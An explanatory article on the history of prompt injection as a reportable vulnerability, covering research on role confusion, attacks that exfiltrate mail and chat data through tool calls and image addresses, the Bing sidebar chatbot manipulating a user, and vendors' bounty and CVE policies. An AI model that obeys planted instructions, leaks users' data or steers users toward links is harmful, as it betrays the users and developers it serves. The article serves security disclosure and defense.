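# How prompt injection became a reportable security vulnerability at AI vendors

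## What prompt injection is and what makes a flaw reportable

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker supplies text that the model follows as instructions, against the wishes of the developer or the user. The name dates from 2022. That year and the next, vendors often closed reports of the attack as expected model behaviour. By 2026, several large vendors were paying for some of these reports, and some of the flaws had the same kind of public identifiers as ordinary software flaws. Vendors fixed or paid for others without telling the public.

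### One stream of text

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes standing instructions for it, called the system prompt. The user types a request, and the product often fetches more text for the model to work on, such as a web page or a document. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and all it does is continue that sequence.

Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or an outside tool. The model should treat text under the tool tag as information and never as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the tags separate the roles inside the model. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages of web text under different tags, so that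 the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put an entire short conversation about gardening under the user tag, including passages in the style of the model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the style of those passages outweighed their tag, and the classifiers gave them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

Models do not follow every instruction they meet, but a model that resists the usual attempts very well can still fail when an attacker finds better wording. In another of the experiments, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Most of the OpenAI models in the test, all released in 2025, complied at most 2% of the time, and one complied 26%. When Ye and colleagues added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, compliance rose to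 between 56% and 70%.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older flaw, and the comparison is useful partly because it is imperfect. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose an online shop has a search box. The flaw arises in roughly the steps given in the glossary of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of flaw types: the shop's code reads what the visitor typed, fails to check it properly for dangerous characters, pastes it into a query and sends the query to the database. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can then make the database run it, and perhaps return the customer list. The proper remedy is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

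In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be, because a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions for a remedy to enforce. He preferred to compare it to the "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged component that an outsider without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered a language model "inherently confusable" and said the developer's job is to limit how often it goes wrong and how much damage follows.

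### Who attacks and who is harmed

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts these attacks by the attacker's position. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might type a message that overrides a shop's instructions to its support chatbot and gets the chatbot to reveal its system prompt or misuse a tool connected to the shop's database. This mainly harms the developer or the business that runs the chatbot.

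In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the product directly but plants text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page, or a code comment. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Indirect injection often harms the user, who did nothing wrong and may have no way of noticing the attack.

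A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own content rules, for instance by explaining how to make a drug. The attacker is the user, usually working in their own session, and any harm falls on other people or on the vendor's reputation.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), who helped make "prompt injection" the standard term, complained about this in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". Developers who think injection means embarrassing chatbot output tend to conclude that it doesn't affect them. The two can overlap, though, and NIST notes that an attacker can put jailbreak wording inside an indirect injection to help the planted instructions override the developer's.

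### The email assistant

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that reads a user's mailbox and answers questions about it. The assistant is an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions. A program sends the model text, carries out the tool calls the model returns (search the mailbox, open a message, send a reply) and includes the results in the next prompt.

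An attacker sends the user an email containing a paragraph that tells the AI assistant to find the user's password-reset messages and forward them to an outside address. When the user later asks for a summary of new mail, the model receives the attacker's paragraph with the rest of the mail and follows it. The assistant's software runs the searches and sends the results to the attacker, while the user sees a summary. Security professionals use the term "data exfiltration" for the transfer of private data to an attacker.

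The attack required three things. The model had to follow instructions in text from a stranger. The assistant had to have access to the whole mailbox, including messages it didn't need to summarize new mail. Data also had to have a way to leave. Sending mail is the obvious way, but loading images from the web also works, because an image's address can carry stolen text to the server that hosts the image.

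*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) similarly divides such cases into access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison assumes the model will obey injected instructions and lists exposure instead, because a designer can limit exposure.

The vendor could train the model to ignore such paragraphs more often, narrow the assistant's access to the mailbox, or close the channel that lets data out. Willison listed fourteen examples of this kind of attack on commercial products between April 2023 and February 2025, and wrote that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by locking down the channel. That stops the leak, but the model is just as likely to follow injected instructions as before. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that it has fixed the flaw, and then reopen it by adding another feature with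 an outgoing connection.

An assistant that can delete mail can also do damage without leaking anything. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a broader design rule from Meta, the "Rule of Two", which covers such cases. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Meta offers the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and vendors have openly acknowledged that models can't yet do this. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison quotes.

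### Weakness, vulnerability and exploit

Security people use "weakness" more narrowly than everyone else does, to mean a type of flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) defines it as a condition in a software, hardware or service component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. SQL injection, for example, is listed as CWE-89.

A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such harm includes reading private data, altering data that should not change, or putting a service out of action. The faulty search box in version 2.3 of the shop's software would be a vulnerability. An exploit is whatever an attacker uses to take advantage of it, in this case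 the fragment of SQL typed into the box.

In the email assistant example, the attacker's message is the exploit, and the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions looks like a weakness. People still disagree about whether that means the assistant built on the model has a vulnerability, and whose vulnerability it would be.

Prompt injection has had its own entry in the CWE catalogue since version 4.16. A contributor submitted the entry, CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, in June 2024. Under the accompanying guidance, analysts should label a flaw by its root cause, so jailbreaks, and products that build prompts from sources they should not have trusted, may belong under a different number. The email assistant could fall into that second group. Analysts also misapply the label. One of the 32 vulnerability records that cite CWE-1427 is IBM's, for a flaw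 in its IBM i operating system that lets a user run code with administrator privileges, and the description has nothing to do with language models. The number of records under the label is therefore a poor measure of how many injection flaws there are.

### From a private report to a public record

Suppose a researcher finds the hole in the shop software. She first looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, the published rules on how to report flaws and which reports the vendor accepts. If the vendor runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, its rules also state which kinds of flaw are in scope, meaning the programme accepts them. A hole that exposes the customer list would normally be in scope, while a complaint that the search box returns silly results would be out of scope.

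In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, and both keep it confidential while the vendor prepares a fix. This embargo can last from a few days to several months, and publication follows. The CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy.

The vulnerability may then get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number such as CVE-2025-32711. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that the vendor, its customers and the makers of security tools can be sure they are discussing the same thing. The CVE identifier here would cover only the flaw in this shop's search box, while CWE-89 covers every SQL injection flaw.

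CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs, assign CVE identifiers. Many CNAs are vendors that assign identifiers for their own products. Under the rules, the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, has the first opportunity to assign one. The company with the most to lose from a public record therefore often decides first whether to create it, within rules that leave room for judgement.

Many records also carry a CVSS score, a measure of severity from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something first, and how badly the attack affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a number. In November 2026 Amazon published a record for a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted development environment with a coding agent. Crafted content that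 the agent repeated back to the user could let an outsider run commands. Amazon scored the flaw 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 7.5 under version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate question about whether the attack depends on particular conditions, and Amazon answered that it did. Its description says that the flaw arose in combination with certain models. The CVSS questions suit a database or a web server, but none of them covers how often a model follows the injected text.

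### Four senses of "reportable"

When people say that prompt injection is now a reportable vulnerability, they may mean that the vendor accepts the report as describing a security flaw, that the vendor pays for the report, that the flaw gets a public identifier, or that the vendor tells users the flaw existed.

A flaw like the hole in the shop software is usually reportable in all of these senses at once. Customers run the software on their own machines and must install the update, so the vendor has to tell them about it, usually with an identifier. The vendor runs the email assistant itself, so a flaw there is a server-side flaw, which the vendor can fix overnight without any action by users. It could accept the researcher's report, pay her, close the channel and publish nothing. The flaw would then be reportable in only the first two senses, and the user whose password resets had already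 gone out would get no notice from the vendor.

A vendor with no bounty programme can accept a report and issue an identifier without paying anything. Amazon published its Kiro Web record even though it had already dealt with the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. An organisation other than the vendor can also assign the identifier. VulnCheck, which is also a CNA, did so in November 2026 for a flaw in OpsTree's REMS software that let logged-in users extract the system prompt.

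Users sometimes learn of a flaw even though the vendor has confirmed very little. *Policy Pulse* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a report that the security company Adversa AI sent to xAI in June 2026 about an injection that leaked users' conversation prompts. xAI acknowledged receiving the report, which is not the same as accepting it, and gave no details or timetable for a fix. Adversa published in August, after xAI had not answered two follow-up messages.

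The lack of a CVE identifier also proves little about whether a flaw is real. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies that the CVE programme is "not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", and that they should still fix web application flaws that do not qualify for an identifier. According to *Policy Pulse*, this was the first federal directive text its writers had seen that a researcher could cite against a vendor who dismisses a finding because it has no identifier.

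"Reportable" also has a meaning in European law. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify the authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Because this duty begins with an attack, a researcher who demonstrates the email leak on her own test account and tells only the vendor does not trigger it.

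## The first reports and the vendors' refusals, 2022 to 2023

### The reports of 2022

OpenAI received the first known security report of prompt injection on 3 May 2022, before the attack had a name. It came from Preamble, a small AI safety company that had found the problem while giving classification tasks to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble's published timeline also lists further examples sent on 4 May and suggestions for reducing the risk sent on 19 May, but no answer from OpenAI on whether the report described a security flaw.

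Preamble kept quiet about its finding for more than four months, and in the meantime other people found the same vulnerability. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, which the user called "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with the first use of the term, four months before his own.

The attack became widely known in September 2022, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. In the first, he asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions and write "Haha pwned!!" instead, and GPT-3 complied. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, reprinted the examples and proposed the name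 "prompt injection". He called the trick a form of security exploit because businesses were already building products on GPT-3 by joining a customer's text to a fixed prompt, the same structure Goodside had used.

Willison at first hoped for a fix like the parameterised query, which would send instructions and data to the model separately. One of OpenAI's models already accepted them separately, but it still followed instructions in the data. By April 2023 he had added a note saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the day.

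Within days of Goodside's posts, people were using the attack on a real product. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Users got it to reveal its instructions, to threaten the US president and to accuse a senator of being the Zodiac Killer. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot had no private data to leak and could only post replies. The attackers typed the injections themselves, and they did it for fun.

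Another early argument was that prompt injection was the wrong sort of thing for a bug report. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quoted the software engineer known as glyph, who pointed out that the remedies for SQL injection work by correcting a programmer's syntax mistake. "Prompt injection isn't an error!", glyph wrote, since a language model has no formal syntax to get wrong. Willison was still worried about prompt injection, because he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat this.

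Preamble released its report on 22 September. In a comment under a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2022), Preamble's Jon Cefalu explained that the issue was all over the news and that attackers had begun using it "in the wild". Preamble later wrote in *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* that GPT-3 had no quick, easy fix, so the flaw was still there when others found it. This is Preamble's own account, and the company had an interest in credit for the discovery, but *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, also names Cefalu as the first to report it.

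### Attacks through web pages

In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model. A student, Kevin Liu, soon used a direct injection to make it print its system prompt. Microsoft confirmed that the prompt was genuine and described it as "part of an evolving list of controls", according to an Ars Technica article preserved in the AI Incident Database. In that answer, Microsoft treated the leak as a matter of adjusting the product and left open whether it was a security flaw.

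Liu had attacked a chatbot in his own session. In the same month, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that a third party could attack a user's assistant by planting instructions in a web page or email that the assistant read. They named the technique indirect prompt injection.

Koltermann (2023) reports in *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation* that Greshake and Endres, of the security company sequire technology, brought the idea to researchers at the German institute CISPA in mid-February and that the first write-up took a week. The group did not yet have access to Bing Chat, so they built mock assistants on OpenAI's models with pretend tools for search, email, an address book and long-term memory. In one demonstration, an email containing an injection caused the assistant to forward that injection to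 the user's contacts, like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its memory, which compromised it again in a later session.

Once the researchers could use Bing Chat, they tried the attack on the real product. Microsoft's Edge browser had an optional sidebar in which the chatbot could read the page on screen, including text the user couldn't see. The researchers hid an instruction on a page telling the chatbot to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. In one session, a researcher played a journalist asking about the weather. The chatbot asked about his work, then whether he wrote under his real name, and finally pressed him to open a link. Microsoft's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it didn't block similar text in a web page.

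Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but did not measure how often they worked. They used local files instead of live web pages to avoid harming anyone. Their attempts to manipulate the coding assistant GitHub Copilot became much less effective inside larger programs. Still, many of the injections worked on the first try, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required.

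Greshake and colleagues reported the attacks to OpenAI and Microsoft. They called it "a grey area" whether this was a completely undiscovered vulnerability, because it was already common knowledge that prompts steer language models. The new elements were how the prompt reached the model and whom the attack harmed.

In Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Microsoft said it was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. OpenAI didn't answer Vice's questions, but it had just published ChatML, a format that labels each piece of text with its source. Its developers wrote that the labels offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". They evidently considered injection a real problem and expected to deal with it by improving the model. In August, Koltermann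 wrote that the vulnerabilities were so complex that the vendors had not yet been able to fix them fully.

### OpenAI's bug bounty

OpenAI opened a bug bounty programme on 11 April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Bugcrowd, a company that runs such programmes, handled the reports. Most flaws earned rewards of $200 to $6,500, and the maximum was $20,000.

The rules treated model behaviour separately. OpenAI wrote that "model safety issues" do not fit well in a bug bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes substantial research and a broader approach. It asked researchers to submit them through a feedback form, where the reports could help improve the model but would earn no reward. Issues concerning "the content of model prompts and responses" were "strictly out of scope" unless they had "an additional directly verifiable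 security impact on an in-scope service". TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quoted the same wording at the launch.

OpenAI's stated reason was that its engineers could not fix these problems the way they fix ordinary bugs. In a bounty programme, an engineer changes the code to fix each valid finding, and the company can then close the report and pay the person who submitted it. When a prompt makes the model misbehave, there is no faulty line of code to change. The company can train the model to refuse that prompt, but a reworded version may still work.

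The examples in a later copy of the rules are nearly all things users do in their own sessions, such as jailbreaking the model, getting it to say "bad things" and getting it to pretend to be a computer. None involves a stranger's text or a user who loses data. An email that made an assistant leak someone's messages would seem to fall under the exclusion, because the issue would be with the content of a prompt. But it would also have a verifiable effect on security, which would seem to make it eligible. The wording left OpenAI to decide whether such a report qualified. Its later safety bounty has kept part of the old test, and may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they have "discrete remediation steps".

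The programme also required researchers to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI allowed publication. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted" because issues OpenAI chose not to fix could still put people at risk, and the public should know about them. OpenAI had received a report of one such issue two days before the programme opened.

### Conversations that leaked through images

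ChatGPT could display images in its answers, which made possible the data theft described earlier, where an image's address carries stolen text to the server hosting the image. The model wrote markup containing the address, and the user's browser fetched the image automatically.

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found this leak at the end of March 2023. In his version, the victim copied text from a malicious website and pasted it into ChatGPT without noticing that the site had added something. He wrote in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that the attack didn't take advantage of any vulnerabilities and only combined a set of tricks. He agreed that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but he also thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from answering with images in this way, because it gave malicious websites much more influence over the chatbot's answers.

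Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, found the leak independently a few days later and reported it to OpenAI on 9 April. OpenAI was then introducing plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT fetch web pages and use other companies' services, and he pointed out that they would let an attacker exploit the leak remotely. He recounts in *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023) that, after some back and forth, OpenAI told him the image behaviour was a feature and that it planned no changes.

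This is the clearest refusal of the period, although OpenAI's reasoning is known only from Rehberger's paraphrase. He doesn't say that OpenAI relied on the exclusion for model problems in its bounty rules. That exclusion would have fit poorly, because calling something a feature means it works as designed, whereas OpenAI acknowledged in the rules that model problems were real and said they were hard to fix one at a time. Displaying images was also ordinary product code, which OpenAI could change at any time.

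Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* that he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over several months, with little or no success. He had also written to the makers of individual plugins, some of whom never replied, and he argued that OpenAI could protect all the plugins by changing ChatGPT itself. In September 2023 he sent OpenAI a draft of Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* and received only an automated response.

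### From pasted text to private mail

While OpenAI was declining to change the image feature, ChatGPT was gaining access to much more data through plugins. Samoilenko's attack required the victim to paste in the malicious text, and there was little to steal except the conversation. A plugin that fetched web pages could bring in malicious text without any pasting, and a plugin connected to a mailbox gave attackers emails to steal.

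In May 2023 Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page containing an injection. The injection caused ChatGPT to fetch the latest email from a Gmail account through a plugin made by Zapier, then send out a summary through the plugin that had loaded the page. Willison described this as the first working demonstration he had seen of an injection stealing private data through ChatGPT's plugins. Zapier fixed the problem on its side.

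Google's assistant, Bard, became vulnerable to the same kind of attack in September, when Extensions gave it access to users' Gmail, Docs and Drive. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger observed that an attacker can share a Google document with someone who never asked for it. If the victim's later search or question brought that document into the conversation, Bard would also read the attacker's instructions. Rehberger used such a document to copy a user's chat history into a Google document of his own.

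In August Rehberger had found the image leak in Generative AI Studio, a developer tool on Google's Vertex AI platform. He rated it only medium in Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*, because the tool couldn't yet fetch outside content and an attack depended mainly on somebody pasting in untrusted text. Both products tended to follow injected instructions and leaked data in much the same way, but the leak was far more dangerous in Bard because Bard could read documents from strangers.

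The users of the remote-work bot in September 2022 attacked a company by typing into its product. The main change by late 2023 was that an assistant's user could be the victim, and checking what they had typed themselves would not have helped them.

### Four vendors and one leak

Rehberger reported the image leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, the day before he reported it to OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and told him on 15 June that it had a fix. The part of the fix he could see, described in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, was a Content Security Policy that Bing now sent to the browser, listing the servers from which a page may load material. It allowed images from four Microsoft addresses. His earlier attacks stopped working. Microsoft also fixed a variant in its Azure AI Playground, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI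 Playground*.

Anthropic received a report about its assistant, Claude, on 12 July, validated it on the 18th and closed it on the 26th. Claude stopped loading images automatically and instead showed a button for the user to click. In Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Rehberger called this imperfect but said it dealt with the automatic leak.

Google was the quickest to accept a report. On 30 August it confirmed within 22 minutes that the Vertex AI leak was a security issue, and on 16 September it paid a reward to the researcher who reported it. Google fixed the leak by no longer rendering links and images in the model's answers. The researcher reported the Bard leak on 19 September, and when he asked about it a month later, Google said it had fixed that too.

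Google was much slower to fix NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about a user's documents. It had already paid for a report of the same kind of leak when Rehberger reported one in NotebookLM on 4 December 2023. Google quickly confirmed the leak but still had not fixed it 132 days later, when he published *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024) on Embrace The Red. The product team then contacted him, and a fix was out by 19 April.

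All of these dates come from Rehberger, who made the reports, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies answered other people. They do show that OpenAI's answer was not standard across the industry in 2023, since Microsoft, Anthropic and Google each accepted the leak as something to fix. Google also paid for at least one report. Rehberger gives no CVE identifier in his accounts of the Bing Chat, Claude, Vertex AI and Bard fixes. His later finding in Microsoft's Copilot, described in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, does have one, CVE-2026-24299.

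### Why the leak was easy to fix and the model wasn't

The leak occurred when the model produced some text and ordinary code in the web page or app interpreted part of it as an image and sent a request to fetch it. Engineers could rewrite that code like any other program. Once Microsoft's policy was in place, the browser blocked requests to any server that wasn't on the list, no matter what the model wrote. Rehberger could check the fix by running his old attacks again. By the standard in OpenAI's bounty rules, this was a discrete bug that a company could fix directly.

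None of the fixes he could observe required the model to recognise an injection. Bing Chat could still follow instructions in a web page, and Greshake and colleagues' attacks, which made it give false summaries or persuade users to follow a link, did not need an image. Anthropic's button left a similar gap, since an injected prompt could make the model try to persuade the user to click it.

Data can also leak through addresses that a security policy allows. Bard already had a Content Security Policy when Rehberger attacked it. The policy allowed Google's own addresses, and Google let outsiders run small programs at some of them, so he used one to receive the data. Google left the policy unchanged, and Rehberger inferred that the company had begun filtering what an image's address could contain. In January 2026 Willison described nearly the same mistake in the email assistant of another company,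 Superhuman. Its policy allowed images from a Google address that also hosts forms, and an attacker could use a form to collect the victim's mail. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the problem. Both repairs were ordinary engineering, and each blocked only the routes that someone had thought of.

OpenAI changed its position in December 2023, more than eight months after the first report. The day before, Rehberger had leaked a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. His Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how ChatGPT's web page now checked with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying it. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria. Willison (2023) welcomed the change but found it "a bit weird" that OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from outside servers. In Rehberger's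 quick tests, some outside images still loaded, enough to leak a few characters at a time. The check ran only in the web version, so the iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack.

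## Which injection reports bug bounties accept

### Harm to someone other than the attacker

In the second half of 2023, while OpenAI was still treating ChatGPT's image leak as a feature, Microsoft and Google added prompt injection to their rules for judging reports. Under both companies' rules, which are roughly the same, an injection counts if the researcher can show that it harms someone other than the attacker. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in 2026.

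Microsoft went first, in August, when *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* added entries for AI products to the "bug bar", the table Microsoft's security staff use to rate the severity of flaws. One category, "inference manipulation", covers attacks that change a model's response to a request without changing the model. Microsoft said the ability to insert text into a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". Inserting a command that made the model do a completely different task would qualify, but inserting irrelevant information would not.

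The command also had to affect someone other than the attacker. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, the report was out of scope, and Microsoft asked researchers to submit it through the product's feedback channel, as they would any other non-security bug. Microsoft rated the flaw as more severe if other users saw the response or if it influenced decisions that affected them.

Google published its bug bounty criteria on 26 October as a table of attack scenarios. Google (2023) accepted injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of their account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. Jailbreaks and false answers that people produce in their own sessions were out of scope.

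A researcher can meet this test without harming anyone. Microsoft forbids bounty hunters to access data that isn't their own, but encourages them to create a few test accounts and attack one from another. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* tell researchers to target only their own accounts. For the email assistant, a researcher would send the injected message from one test account to a second, ask the second account's assistant for a summary, and show that the second account's password-reset messages had arrived at the outside address. The vendor's engineers can then repeat these steps.

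Bug bounties differ on whether they accept leaks of the system prompt. Microsoft's severity table lists system prompt extraction as "not in scope" whatever the prompt contains, so Kevin Liu's discovery in Bing Chat would not earn a bounty. Google accepts such a report only if the extracted prompt includes sensitive information. A type of flaw that Microsoft's bounty excludes can still get a public record when it occurs in another vendor's software, as when VulnCheck assigned a CVE identifier to a system prompt leak in OpsTree's software.

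### Microsoft's severity table

By November 2024, Microsoft had rewritten the injection entry to focus on what the attacker gains. It rated an injection Critical if an attacker could take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user had to do something first, such as click a link, the rating was Important. Microsoft classed an injection that only influenced the output as a "content-related issue" and assessed it separately under its responsible AI principles.

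The 2024 table was narrower than the 2023 version. In 2023, Microsoft was willing to call an injected command a vulnerability if it gave the model a completely different task, and rated it higher if other users saw the result. Under the 2024 table, a misleading answer was not by itself a security matter, even when a victim read it. Microsoft cites Greshake and colleagues beside the entry, but the false summaries in their paper would have counted as a content issue. Their chatbot that pressed a user to open a link might have been rated Important if the link led to data theft.

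Payment depends on the severity rating. Microsoft opened a bounty for its AI assistant on 12 October 2023, with awards of $2,000 to $15,000, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*. In November 2024 it raised the range to $4,000–$30,000, depending on severity and the quality of the report. A Critical injection earned $12,000 to $30,000 and an Important one $4,000 to $12,000, while lower ratings earned nothing. For reports of the highest quality, an injection that worked without a click from the victim therefore earned $18,000 more than one that needed a click.

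0DIN, another bounty programme for AI flaws, also considers what the victim has to do. It treats attacks that need no human interaction as the most severe and pays nothing for attacks that require telling the victim to paste a prompt into an agent. Samoilenko's 2023 attack would be borderline, because the victim pasted in the malicious text without knowing it was there.

Some of Microsoft's other exclusions give it considerable discretion. One covers cases where the model only pretends to run code or supposedly reveals its system prompt, because a model can invent both and fool the researcher. Another covers "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". Injection as a whole could fit that description, since vendors are always working to make models resist it. Read broadly, the clause would let Microsoft refuse to pay for almost any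 injection, although its severity table plainly treats some as worth paying for.

### What Google excludes

Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports in its abuse bounty, which began as a programme for problems like fake reviews on Google Maps. The bounty's rules distinguished security vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are often "inherent to product features" and need safeguards against large-scale misuse. Google therefore paid for injection reports without having to call them security vulnerabilities. Awards ranged from $100 to $13,337, depending on how much harm an attack could do and how probable it was. The probability depended partly on how likely a victim was to notice the attack.

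The 2023 criteria also did not specifically cover injections that only copied data. They required an injection to change the victim's account or affect a decision. Making the email assistant send data in a message changes the account, but leaking the same data through an image's address does not. Google would probably have accepted a report of the image leak anyway, because it had already paid for one in Vertex AI and the criteria also covered any flaw that clearly met the general conditions for a security or abuse issue.

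On 6 October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program at Google. Google engineering managers Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. News reports then disagreed about the new program's scope. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were all excluded, but heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* listed injections among the qualifying bugs.

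Google's bug bounty programme pays for some prompt injection reports. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. In one, an indirect injection causes Google Home to unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account, which is very similar to the attack on the email assistant.

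The exclusion concerns content. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that it does not consider a reward programme the right format for "content-related issues". TechRadar quotes Google's request that researchers send "content-based issues, including jailbreaks and alignment issues" through each product's feedback function. SecurityWeek also lists attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval as in scope, and indirect injection is an obvious way to carry out such an attack.

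Google sorts reports by their result, which almost amounts to accepting indirect injections and refusing direct ones. But an email that only made the assistant write a rude summary would probably still be a content issue, even though the injection was indirect. A user who typed an injection and got data the product should have withheld from them might qualify, because the new programme also pays for attacks that bypass access controls.

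Google's programme has eight categories, and the top two are harmful actions on a victim's account and theft of sensitive data. Another covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, which would include Greshake and colleagues' demonstration of an assistant that saved part of an attack in its memory. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of harmful actions in flagship products such as Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 in products such as AI Studio. Reports of data theft earn up to $15,000 in either group. Bonuses for quality and novelty can bring a single award to $30,000.

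Google now describes the most serious category as attacks on a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". It has also put security and abuse awards into a single table, so an injection that takes over someone's account no longer falls under a programme meant for abuse reports.

### Why jailbreaks go elsewhere

Jailbreaks also make a model disobey its developer, but Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons from Google's experience for excluding them. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. It is difficult to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so "fully mitigating them may be completely infeasible".

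Only the point about the user's own session distinguishes a jailbreak from the attack on the email assistant. An attacker can also reword an injection endlessly, and two differently worded emails may exploit the same weakness in the model. An injection report is easier to handle when the harm depends on a part of the product that engineers can change, as in the image leaks. Google can then treat all reports of the same leak as duplicates and close them with one fix. If the only remedy is to train the model to resist injections, injection reports raise the same difficulties as jailbreak reports.

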